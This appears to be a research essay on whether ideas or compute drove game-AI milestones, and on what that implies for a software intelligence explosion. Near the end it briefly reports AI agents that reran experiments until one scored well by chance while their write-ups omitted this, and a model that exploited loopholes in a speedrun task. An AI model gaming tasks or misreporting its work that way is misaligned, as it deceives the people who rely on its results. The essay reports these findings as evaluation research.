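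Sutton himself now doesn't treat the lesson as a law. He told Patel it was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and that the experience of 70 years need not apply to the next 70.

Poker is the clearest evidence that ideas matter, though some people take the bitter lesson to mean they don't. Faster computers would not have made chess-style search sound in poker, and linear programming needed far too much memory to solve limit hold'em, so researchers first had to find methods that could make good use of more computing.

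In the bitter lesson, Sutton criticizes relying on knowledge about the particular problem, such as which poker hands are alike. New ideas about how to search and learn are compatible with the lesson. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was "merely a scaling up" of the approach behind TD-Gammon, a much earlier backgammon program, but also that AlphaGo's way of searching was new. OpenAI was less careful and came close to dismissing ideas when it called scale the fundamental improvement that OpenAI Five needed.

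### Language models at the poker table

Some versions of the lesson go further than Sutton's. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), which the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* quotes, DeepMind researchers wrote that generic models have tended to overtake "more specialized domain-specific approaches, eventually". Sutton's essay is about general methods, and a general method can produce a specialised program. AlphaZero's method works for several games, but each trained network plays only one. Language models are a good test of DeepMind's version because their developers build them for a wide range of tasks.

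Several tournaments have pitted language models against each other. On 2–4 February 2026, the top eight models on the poker leaderboard of Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform for testing AI models on games, met in a heads-up no-limit event announced in Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026). OpenAI's o3 won an earlier five-day tournament of nine chatbots, but the players struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. No model dominated Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, another contest between language models. Such events rank the models but can't show how they compare with specialist programs.

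Provost and colleagues made that comparison by having each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. The models received a text description of each hand and had no calculators or other tools. Li and colleagues later tested newer models against the same opponent, with and without a set of poker rules. The table combines both sets of results, with standard errors.

| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (mbb/game) |
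| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 ± 256 |
| Folding whenever possible | 646 ± 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 ± 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 86 |
| Slumbot | 194 ± 41 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 |
| Poker rules without a language model | 132 ± 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules | 80 ± 29 |
| GPT-5.5 with the rules | 57 ± 21 |

Progress was fast. GPT-4 would have lost less by folding every hand, while GPT-5.3, less than three years newer, lost about as much as Slumbot did. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, though its lead over Slumbot is within the margin of error. General models had roughly caught up with the champion specialist of 2018, but not with the specialist of 2022. For a rough comparison with people, Libratus beat its four professional opponents by 147 mbb/game. In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* showed no language model with a winning record, but AI companies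 have released stronger models since then.

These scores probably overstate how well the language models play. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it gains from actions that lose money against a near-perfect player but doesn't exploit predictable play. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses Rock breaks even against an equilibrium opponent. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first public cards almost only with the very best hands, so an attentive opponent could infer what it held. It also confused suited and unsuited cards in about 2% of hands. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) identifies a related weakness, a gap between what the models' reasoning recommends and what they do.

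The rules in Li and colleagues' test came from experienced poker players among the researchers and cover about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand. Ordinary software picks out the rules that apply and narrows the choice of actions, then the language model makes the final decision. This cut GPT-5.5's losses by more than half. The rules alone did only as well as GPT-5.5 alone, so the combination was better than either part.

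This is another case of human knowledge helping in the short term. If the lesson holds, the rules should become less useful as models improve. The gain was smaller for GPT-5.5 (75 mbb/game) than for Claude Opus 4.6 (124), but the rules cut the two models' losses by similar shares, 57% and 61%. Claude's gain is also uncertain, because the margin of error that Li and colleagues list for its score without the rules is only about half the one Provost and colleagues reported.

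Li and colleagues contrast their approach with systems that needed millions of core-hours of training, but Modicum's blueprint took only 700. Language models are also expensive to run. At about $0.30 a hand, 480 hands of GPT-5.5 with the rules would cost as much as Pluribus's entire blueprint. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 in total and took nearly eight minutes per hand. For anyone who only wants to play poker, a specialized program is still stronger and far cheaper.

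Other tests suggest that more reasoning could close some of the gap. *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute* (2026), by the blogger weyxie, tested three Claude models on small invented games. All three did poorly without reasoning, but the two stronger models found or nearly found the equilibrium when they could reason, and they improved with more compute. Real poker is much larger than these games. A language model could also write a specialist program instead of playing poker directly. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, had models do this and ran a six-player tournament between their programs. Claude 4 Sonnet's program came first, but the programs played only each other.

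Even a clear win for a language model over GTO Wizard AI would not clearly support Sutton's own version of the lesson. Language models learn from human writing, which includes poker books and the published output of equilibrium solvers. Sutton told Patel that such models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. GTO Wizard AI learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and it searches during the game, so it is closer than a language model to what Sutton recommends.

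## What set the pace from amateur to top human level

The time from amateur to champion play can mean either the years a research field takes, including time spent waiting for ideas, hardware and money, or the days one training run takes once the method exists. A team can often shorten the training run by using more machines.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has estimated how long AI took to go from amateur to top human level in several games. Draughts took over 30 years (AI Impacts, 2020). Go also took more than 30, from some time before 1987 until 2017, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020). *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, from the first game's release in 1998 to AlphaStar's win over MaNa in December 2018. The starting date is uncertain because it is based on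 private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date depends on accepting a version of AlphaStar that didn't have to move a camera.

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* has no entry for poker or Dota 2. For poker, a rough figure is the time from Loki, an early rule-based program, to Libratus. For Dota 2, the table starts with OpenAI's first one-against-one program in March 2017.

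| Game | Time for the field | Time for one training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poker | About 19 years | Two months (Libratus), eight days (Pluribus) |
| StarCraft II | About 21 years | 44 days, after learning from human games (AlphaStar) |
| Dota 2 | About two years | 180 days (OpenAI Five), two months (Rerun) |

Progress within these periods was very uneven. Before AlphaStar, no StarCraft program had beaten even a strong casual player, so a single project advanced through most of the range of human skill.

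Neither measure of elapsed time shows whether ideas or computing power set the pace. The answer depends on what would have happened with the same ideas and a tenth of the computing power, or with older ideas and ten times as much. Nobody ran those experiments in full, but some results come close.

### Poker

Claudico lost to professionals in 2015, and Libratus beat them in 2017. The professionals finished $732,713 in chips ahead of Claudico. Carnegie Mellon University, which built Claudico, called this a statistical tie because the margin narrowly missed significance. That description is generous, because if luck mattered as much per hand as it did in Libratus's match, two equal sides would finish that far apart only about 6 or 7 times in 100. Luck is also unlikely to explain the swing of about 240 mbb/game between the two matches, although only two of the four professionals played in both.

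It is unclear how much more computing Libratus had than its predecessor, Claudico. *Claudico* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) gave over one million core-hours for the earlier program, while Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017) gave two to three million. Campus Technology put Libratus at around 15 million before the match, but Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* gave three million for its training, and the published figure for its abstraction and blueprint is about six million. Depending on which figures are compared, Libratus had anywhere from the same amount of computing as Claudico to 15 times as much.

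Sandholm told Communications of the ACM that Libratus also had "much better algorithms" for computing a strategy before the match, solving the later part of a hand during play and repairing weaknesses. The team had scrapped Claudico and started again, so comparing the two programs can't establish how much each change contributed.

Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, is better evidence of what older ideas could do with more computing. Libratus's blueprint took about three times as many core-hours but, without search, did no better than this older program. Ten times as much computing would probably not have been enough for Claudico to beat the professionals either, but that is conjecture. Facebook AI's much stronger claim, that even 10,000 times as much would not have been enough for six-player poker, was the developers' untested judgement.

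The same ideas would probably have worked with much less computing. Modicum's blueprint took about 1/8,600 as many core-hours as Libratus's, and its margin against Baby Tartanian8 was 57 mbb/game lower than Libratus's. Libratus beat the professionals by 147 mbb/game, so Modicum would have beaten them too if the difference were the same against humans. It might not be, because people look for weaknesses and Modicum had no overnight repairs. But a version of Libratus with a tenth of the computing would have had a good chance of winning.

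The researchers behind Pluribus said it passed top human level within 20 hours of training, according to GamesBeat's *Facebook’s AI beats human poker champions*. That is about a tenth of the eight-day run, or 1,280 core-hours, and would have cost roughly $15. The 20-hour figure is probably an estimate, because Brown and Sandholm don't give it in their paper, and all the matches against professionals that they describe used the finished program.

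The strategy was far from finished after 20 hours of training. For the later betting rounds, Brown and Sandholm began saving the snapshots that are averaged into the blueprint only after 800 minutes, so there would have been two or three by then, compared with more than 50 at the end. The blueprint could already have been strong, but the training schedule doesn't show whether it was.

Claudico used at least 80 times as many core-hours in 2015 as Pluribus's blueprint needed in 2019, which is the best evidence that ideas set the pace in poker. Claudico's team had more than enough computing for a program like Pluribus but didn't yet know how to build one. CFR dated from 2007, but the search methods that made a rough blueprint good enough came a decade later. Computing still mattered for finding those methods, because Libratus's experiments and evaluation took millions of core-hours.

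### StarCraft II

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on the public server at three points in its training. The last column of the table applies their percentages to the roughly 90,000 ranked players.

| Version | Days of league training | Position among ranked players | Players ranked above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After imitation | 0 | Top 16% | About 14,400 |
| Midpoint | 27 | Top 0.5% | About 450 |
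| Final | 44 | Top 0.15% | About 135 |

AlphaStar was already a good amateur at day 0 because it had learned from human games. The number of players above it halved about every five days until day 27, and about every ten days after that. The slowdown is approximate, since each version played only 30 to 60 games per race and the final version started from the day-27 version's rating.

Progress inside the league still looked fast. One agent created on day 20 was among the hardest to exploit, but five days later newer agents completely dominated it. An agent can improve a lot against other agents without improving as much against people.

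A tenth of the computing would have allowed 4.4 days of league training. At the average rate of the first 27 days, that would have put AlphaStar in about the top 9%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because programs often learn fastest at the start. In the small-scale tests, agents improved a great deal after imitation with only about a twentieth of the full run's steps. But those tests were much simpler, and in the full run AlphaStar was still outside the top 0.2% after 61% of its training. With a tenth of the computing, the 2019 method would probably have produced a very strong amateur but not a Grandmaster.

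TStarBot-X's failed attempts to copy the league on much less hardware are consistent with this. SCC beat two professionals after far less training, but it played only one match-up and used new ways to train exploiters.

It is harder to say what older ideas could have done with ten times the computing. Vinyals and colleagues write that over a decade of competitions, the strongest StarCraft programs had simplified the game, relied on superhuman abilities such as speed, or used hand-written parts. Faster computers do little to improve hand-written rules. A program that learned without human games might have benefited more, but nobody has tested whether ten times as much training would have got it past beginner level.

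Network design also mattered. An imitation agent with the simplest network tested won 7% of its games against the built-in "elite" opponent, while one with the full design won 87%. Several of AlphaStar's components were recent. Pointer networks, which helped it choose units from a list, dated from 2015, the transformer's self-attention from 2017, and V-trace from 2018. These ideas arrived at about the same time as the chips DeepMind used, so we can't tell from the field's history whether a lack of ideas or a lack of computing power had been limiting progress.

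### Dota 2

OpenAI Five improved quickly at first, then much more slowly. The version that lost to professionals in August 2018 had used about 100 petaflop/s-days of computing, an eighth of the final total. According to OpenAI, it had played about 10,000 years of Dota, less than a quarter of the amount played by the end of training.

The final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 30 TrueSkill points. The August version's rating was therefore about 224, compared with 254 for the final version and about 105 for the hand-written program that could beat beginners. The first eighth of the computing thus produced about 80% of the rating gain between beating beginners and beating champions. Berner and colleagues also describe a rapid early rise to 200, and suggest that it is easier to learn to beat weak opponents consistently.

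The program's style of play also changed. Early versions concentrated on large group fights. They could win in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, but had no way to recover if they fell behind. Later versions gave more resources to their strongest heroes and avoided fights when they were losing.

The curve underrates the early versions because the team tested every version on the final edition of the game. It bends around 600 petaflop/s-days, when the team installed a major update and gave the network control over when to pay to revive a dead hero. Berner and colleagues think these changes contributed to the bend. The team kept changing the code and rules throughout the run, and switched to another new edition eight days before the match against the world champions.

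OpenAI attributed the improvement since August 2018 to the extra computing. Rerun casts doubt on this, because it easily beat the final OpenAI Five after using only about one and a half times as much computing as the August version. Rerun had a wider network, the finished code and a game that didn't change during training. These advantages evidently mattered a lot, and most came from design work rather than longer training.

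With the final design, a tenth of the original compute might have been enough. If the saving from smaller batches had lasted throughout Rerun, the total would have been about 47 petaflop/s-days, a sixteenth of OpenAI Five's. This is conjecture, because the team measured that saving only early in training. The August 2018 design fell short with about an eighth of the original compute.

There is almost no evidence on how well older algorithms would have performed with more computing power. PPO was only a year old when the main run started, and OpenAI never trained an earlier algorithm at that scale. An older policy-gradient method might have worked with ten times the computing power, or it might have levelled off well below the professionals.

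### What the crossings say about takeoff speed

The debate about takeoff speed is over how quickly AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Part of the disagreement is about the width of the human range, or how much progress separates a beginner from a champion. AI Impacts' figures for draughts, Go and StarCraft suggest that the range is wide, since AI took decades to cross it in each game. In image classification, AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

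The training runs suggest a much narrower range from amateur to top human level than AI Impacts' times do. OpenAI Five covered most of it within about two months, and AlphaStar went from good amateur to Grandmaster in 44 days. Both sets of figures are accurate, but AI Impacts' times are a better guide to how long people may wait after a program first beats beginners, while the training times better show how fast a program can improve once a method works and a team has enough computing power.

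How long AI takes to go from amateur to top human level also depends on when researchers start. They worked on draughts and Go for decades with methods that could never have reached the top level. OpenAI started on Dota 2 when deep reinforcement learning was already available, and needed about two years. A long interval may therefore show only that work began early, so AI Impacts' figures are weak evidence that AI would move slowly through the human range in a new field.

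Experts misjudged which input was missing. After Libratus won, many thought a program might not master multiplayer poker in the foreseeable future, according to PSC, the Pittsburgh center whose computer ran Libratus and its multiplayer successor, Pluribus. Some expected multiplayer poker to need too much computing, and Brown said of Pluribus, "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap." OpenAI made the opposite mistake with Dota 2, expecting to need new algorithms when existing ones were good enough.

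## What the game results imply for AI research limited by computing power

People who forecast what will happen when AI systems do AI research also disagree about whether ideas or computing power is the scarcer input. If such systems could improve AI algorithms without human help, the better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would find further improvements sooner. In a software-only takeoff, this loop speeds up so much that capability rises rapidly on a fixed stock of chips.

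In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the feedback loop of AI automating AI research could overcome the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

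The main objection is that research needs experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes this case, noting that among the software fields Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress in algorithms. That suggests computing power matters, but it doesn't show whether more research labour could have replaced it.

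### How far labour can replace computing

Both sides use a formula from economics:

*Y* = (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *K* is the computing available for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or AI) and *a* is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing caps the pace of progress, however much labour there is.

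Suppose *a* = 0.5 and *K* stays at 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/*L*)

A hundredfold increase in labour raises the pace from 1 to 1.98, and unlimited labour can only raise it to 2. With σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, so the same increase in labour raises the pace tenfold, and there is no ceiling. The table adds other values of σ and a second weight, which affects the results a lot.

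| σ | Pace with 100 times the labour (*a* = 0.5) | Ceiling (*a* = 0.5) | Ceiling (*a* = 2/3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | 10 | None | None |
| 2.58 | 35 | None | None |

Epoch AI had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that factories are a poor guide because AI researchers with plenty of time could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early, while a washing-machine factory has no equivalent options. Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, a range in which the bottleneck would appear late. With 100 times the labour, research would go 6 times as fast if σ were 0.83 and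 10 times as fast if it were 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it would go 20 or 316 times as fast.

Forethought calculates all its ceilings with *a* = 0.5. If labs divide their budgets efficiently, *a* should equal computing's initial share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.83 from 32 to 7.6. Forethought considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, so its lower value of σ doesn't fit well with this spending share.

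Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the program would go perhaps five times faster with ten times more computing power. If σ = 1, this implies a similar weight on computing, 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. Ten times more labour would then only double the pace.

A faster pace isn't enough for a takeoff, because each improvement also has to make up for the next one being harder to find. Ho and Whitfill measure this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. The loop accelerates only if *r* is above 1. They use annual growth rates of 1.3 for OpenAI's computing, 0.85 for its staff and 1.1 for the efficiency of training language models, all on a logarithmic scale:

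*r* = 1.1 / (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If computing power stays fixed and σ = 1, only labour, which makes up a third of the input, can grow, and *r* falls to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, based on counts of research papers, start above 1 but also fall below it after this correction. They regard all these figures as shaky, partly because paper counts miss ideas that language-model researchers took from computer vision.

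### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ = 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for computing.

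They then changed the input from raw computing power to the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The two estimates differ because a single calculation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, while an experiment the size of the latest model became more expensive.

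The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research computing was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of large experiments a lab could run never changes in their data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, later estimated that the final training runs of released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The categories differ somewhat between the two sources, but research probably used several times as much computing as training, rather than a third as much.

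One of Whitfill and Wu's checks also weakens the higher estimate. When they calculated computing prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the result qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the threshold for whether there is a ceiling.

Forethought has a good reply to the argument that AI research is limited by the computing power needed for large experiments. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed.

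### What the games offer each side

Poker provides the strongest evidence that research labour can replace computing power. The search method that let Modicum use so little computing power came eleven years after CFR, and a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the delay. Enough capable researchers, human or artificial, might have found the method much sooner using ordinary computers. Stratego provides similar evidence, since Ataraxos beat the game's most successful player after training mainly on 16 GPUs for a week.

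The results from Dota 2 and StarCraft II support the objection. PPO was already public when OpenAI Five's main run began, but the run still needed months on hundreds of GPUs to reach the top level of play. The TStarBot-X team knew AlphaStar's method but couldn't make a close copy work at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's training speed. They succeeded against two Grandmasters only after adding more human knowledge, so even in StarCraft II, human labour replaced some of the missing computing power.

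None of these cases measures σ, because nobody varied the number of researchers and the amount of computing separately. They are more useful for the narrower question of whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab that can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. If AI systems became better than human researchers at this extrapolation, the shortage of large experiments would matter less.

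Small experiments were a good guide to what worked in Stratego. Ataraxos used MMD and strongly encouraged varied play early in training. Tests on much smaller games, which needed little compute, had already supported both choices.

In Dota 2, a small experiment made training with many more heroes look easier than it was. Small tests can also favour an algorithm that won't work in larger games. Discounted CFR was far less exploitable than MMD in small board games, but Stratego is much too large for Discounted CFR.

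### Whether the cheap ideas needed expensive runs

In poker and Stratego, the savings were in the computing used to produce the finished program. A software-only takeoff also depends on how much computing researchers need to discover how to build such a program, which can be far more. Libratus, built by the same researchers as Pluribus, took 13 million core-hours of experiments and evaluation. At Pluribus's price per core-hour, that would have cost about $150,000, roughly 1,000 times the cost of Pluribus's blueprint.

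Pluribus probably did not need all of that work. Its most important saving in computing power came from depth-limited search, which Brown and colleagues could test with Modicum and small versions of poker. Ataraxos also seems to have benefited more from the mathematical work behind DeepNash than from DeepNash's multimillion-dollar run, although that run's success may have encouraged others to try.

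In esports, by contrast, the compute-heavy runs came first, and later teams built on their designs. Rerun reused the design that OpenAI Five's longer training run had produced, and TStarBot-X, SCC and ROA-Star all started from AlphaStar's league training method.

Frontier language models may follow the same pattern. Denain and Wu point out that if most computing goes into exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce the result with a fraction of the computing. AI systems trying to go beyond the frontier would have nobody to copy, so they would have to do the exploration themselves.

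### How much computing language-model ideas have needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the computing used in the paper that introduced each one. Many required little computing. Experiments for the Transformer, the network design on which both models depend, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, about 1/1,700 of OpenAI Five's total. Nine innovations needed hardly any FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although testing them could require many GPUs.

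Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more FLOP than GPT-2's training run used, and about half with only eight H100 GPUs. Ataraxos used 16 for its main run. This is good evidence that important ideas don't always need large clusters.

But Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier research and most later tests at large scale. Libratus shows how much these omissions can matter. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the FLOP used also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median innovation in this group would use 10^24 FLOP in 2028, about 15 times OpenAI Five's total. A fixed stock of chips would then soon become a bottleneck, unless researchers were using more computing only because they had it.

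An idea can also take little computing power to find but be valuable only at scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by removing modern features from small models. The features they tested improved efficiency by a factor of less than 10, and others in the literature by less than another factor of 10, so the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

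Most of the rest seems to have come from replacing LSTMs, the type of network OpenAI Five used, with Transformers. A Transformer needed about eight times less computing than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a factor of 77 at 2017 computing budgets. By 2023, the switch to Transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. Their reconstructed total of 3,360 is also well short of 22,000.

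If they are right, much of what looked like steady algorithmic progress came from growing computing budgets, which made a few ideas more and more valuable. That would weaken Forethought's reply, because progress could have continued without many new ideas. It would also mean that past rates of progress overstate what researchers would have achieved with a fixed amount of computing power. Economic forecasts often combine algorithms and hardware into a single quantity called effective compute, which can't represent this effect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model that uses effective compute, acknowledges this limitation.

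A fixed stock of chips could still be very large, so a new idea as good as the Transformer might improve results immediately. But researchers would first have to recognise the idea, and in a small test it might look no better than several modest improvements.

Few of the compute savings from games would carry over directly to frontier models. Grouping poker hands doesn't help a language model, and CFR solves a problem that most language-model training doesn't have. Ataraxos's method of training only on the most informative moves is a better candidate, since it also worked in Generals.io, but Stratego and Generals.io are both board-like games with a clear winner. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) left open to what extent future efficiency gains would be general or specific to one field, and the game results don't resolve that.

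### AI systems that try to do the research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could match a training technique that humans had recently invented and the agents had never seen. In this technique, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new technique.

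Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol came close to matching the human method. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for time. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to have copied existing methods. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and still didn't match its result, so the idea was difficult to carry out as well as to find.

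The budget was close to the 3,072 GPU-hours that Ataraxos needed for its main run and belief network, although that figure excludes the team's earlier experiments. More GPU time might have helped the agents, but hunting for lucky runs reflects poor judgement rather than a lack of computing power. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also found, across eight research tasks, that giving OpenAI's Codex agent faster GPUs didn't improve its papers. Their average score from an automated reviewer went from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper attributes this to poor experiment design.

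There is also some direct evidence that thinking can replace computing. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement about experiments, ran Claude Opus 5.0 with different amounts of reasoning. The model got more out of its experiments when it reasoned more, as Forethought would expect. But the test covers only one model and a limited range of reasoning, so it can't show whether the benefit would continue with thousands of times as much labour.

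For now, automated research seems limited more by the quality of the AI systems doing it than by the supply of chips. That doesn't refute the compute-bottleneck objection, which is about what happens once AI researchers are both capable and plentiful. The main limit may change quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

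Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain per point at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say the tools help them. They think this gain has been rising, so the threshold could be near, but both numbers are very uncertain.

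### Where the analogy breaks down

AI agents do best on research tasks that resemble games. The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached the state of the art, and that it also excelled at exploiting loopholes in the task. The nanoGPT speedrun is a similar contest with a small language model. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, AI systems helped with four recent improvements to its record, but people made the deeper contributions, including Muon, a new training algorithm that cut the time by 21%.

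Research on open-ended questions is harder to score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

Games also come with perfect simulators. The Generals.io team, for example, could test its agent with little computing power in exactly the conditions it would face. Language-model developers have no such simulator for their users' work. They may have to train a very large model to find out whether a change helps frontier models.

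Games also have a fixed target. Once a program beats the best human, researchers can spend years reducing the cost of reaching that level, whereas a frontier lab that halves the cost of training will often spend the savings on a larger model. *GATE* notes that algorithmic progress may make existing capabilities cheaper faster than it creates new ones. Most of the savings in games made existing capabilities cheaper, although Ataraxos also played better than DeepNash.

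The published successes are also a selected sample, because a team that spends $8,000 and fails to beat a champion usually doesn't publish a paper. The TStarBot-X paper is unusual in describing the project's failed attempts. Without knowing how many cheap projects failed, nobody can estimate from the successes how often ideas can replace computing power.

Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group achieves. This would be extremely expensive at frontier scale, but a full training run in Generals.io costs about $1,750, so dozens of teams could take part. Varying the number of researchers as well as the number of GPUs would give an estimate of σ for at least one game.
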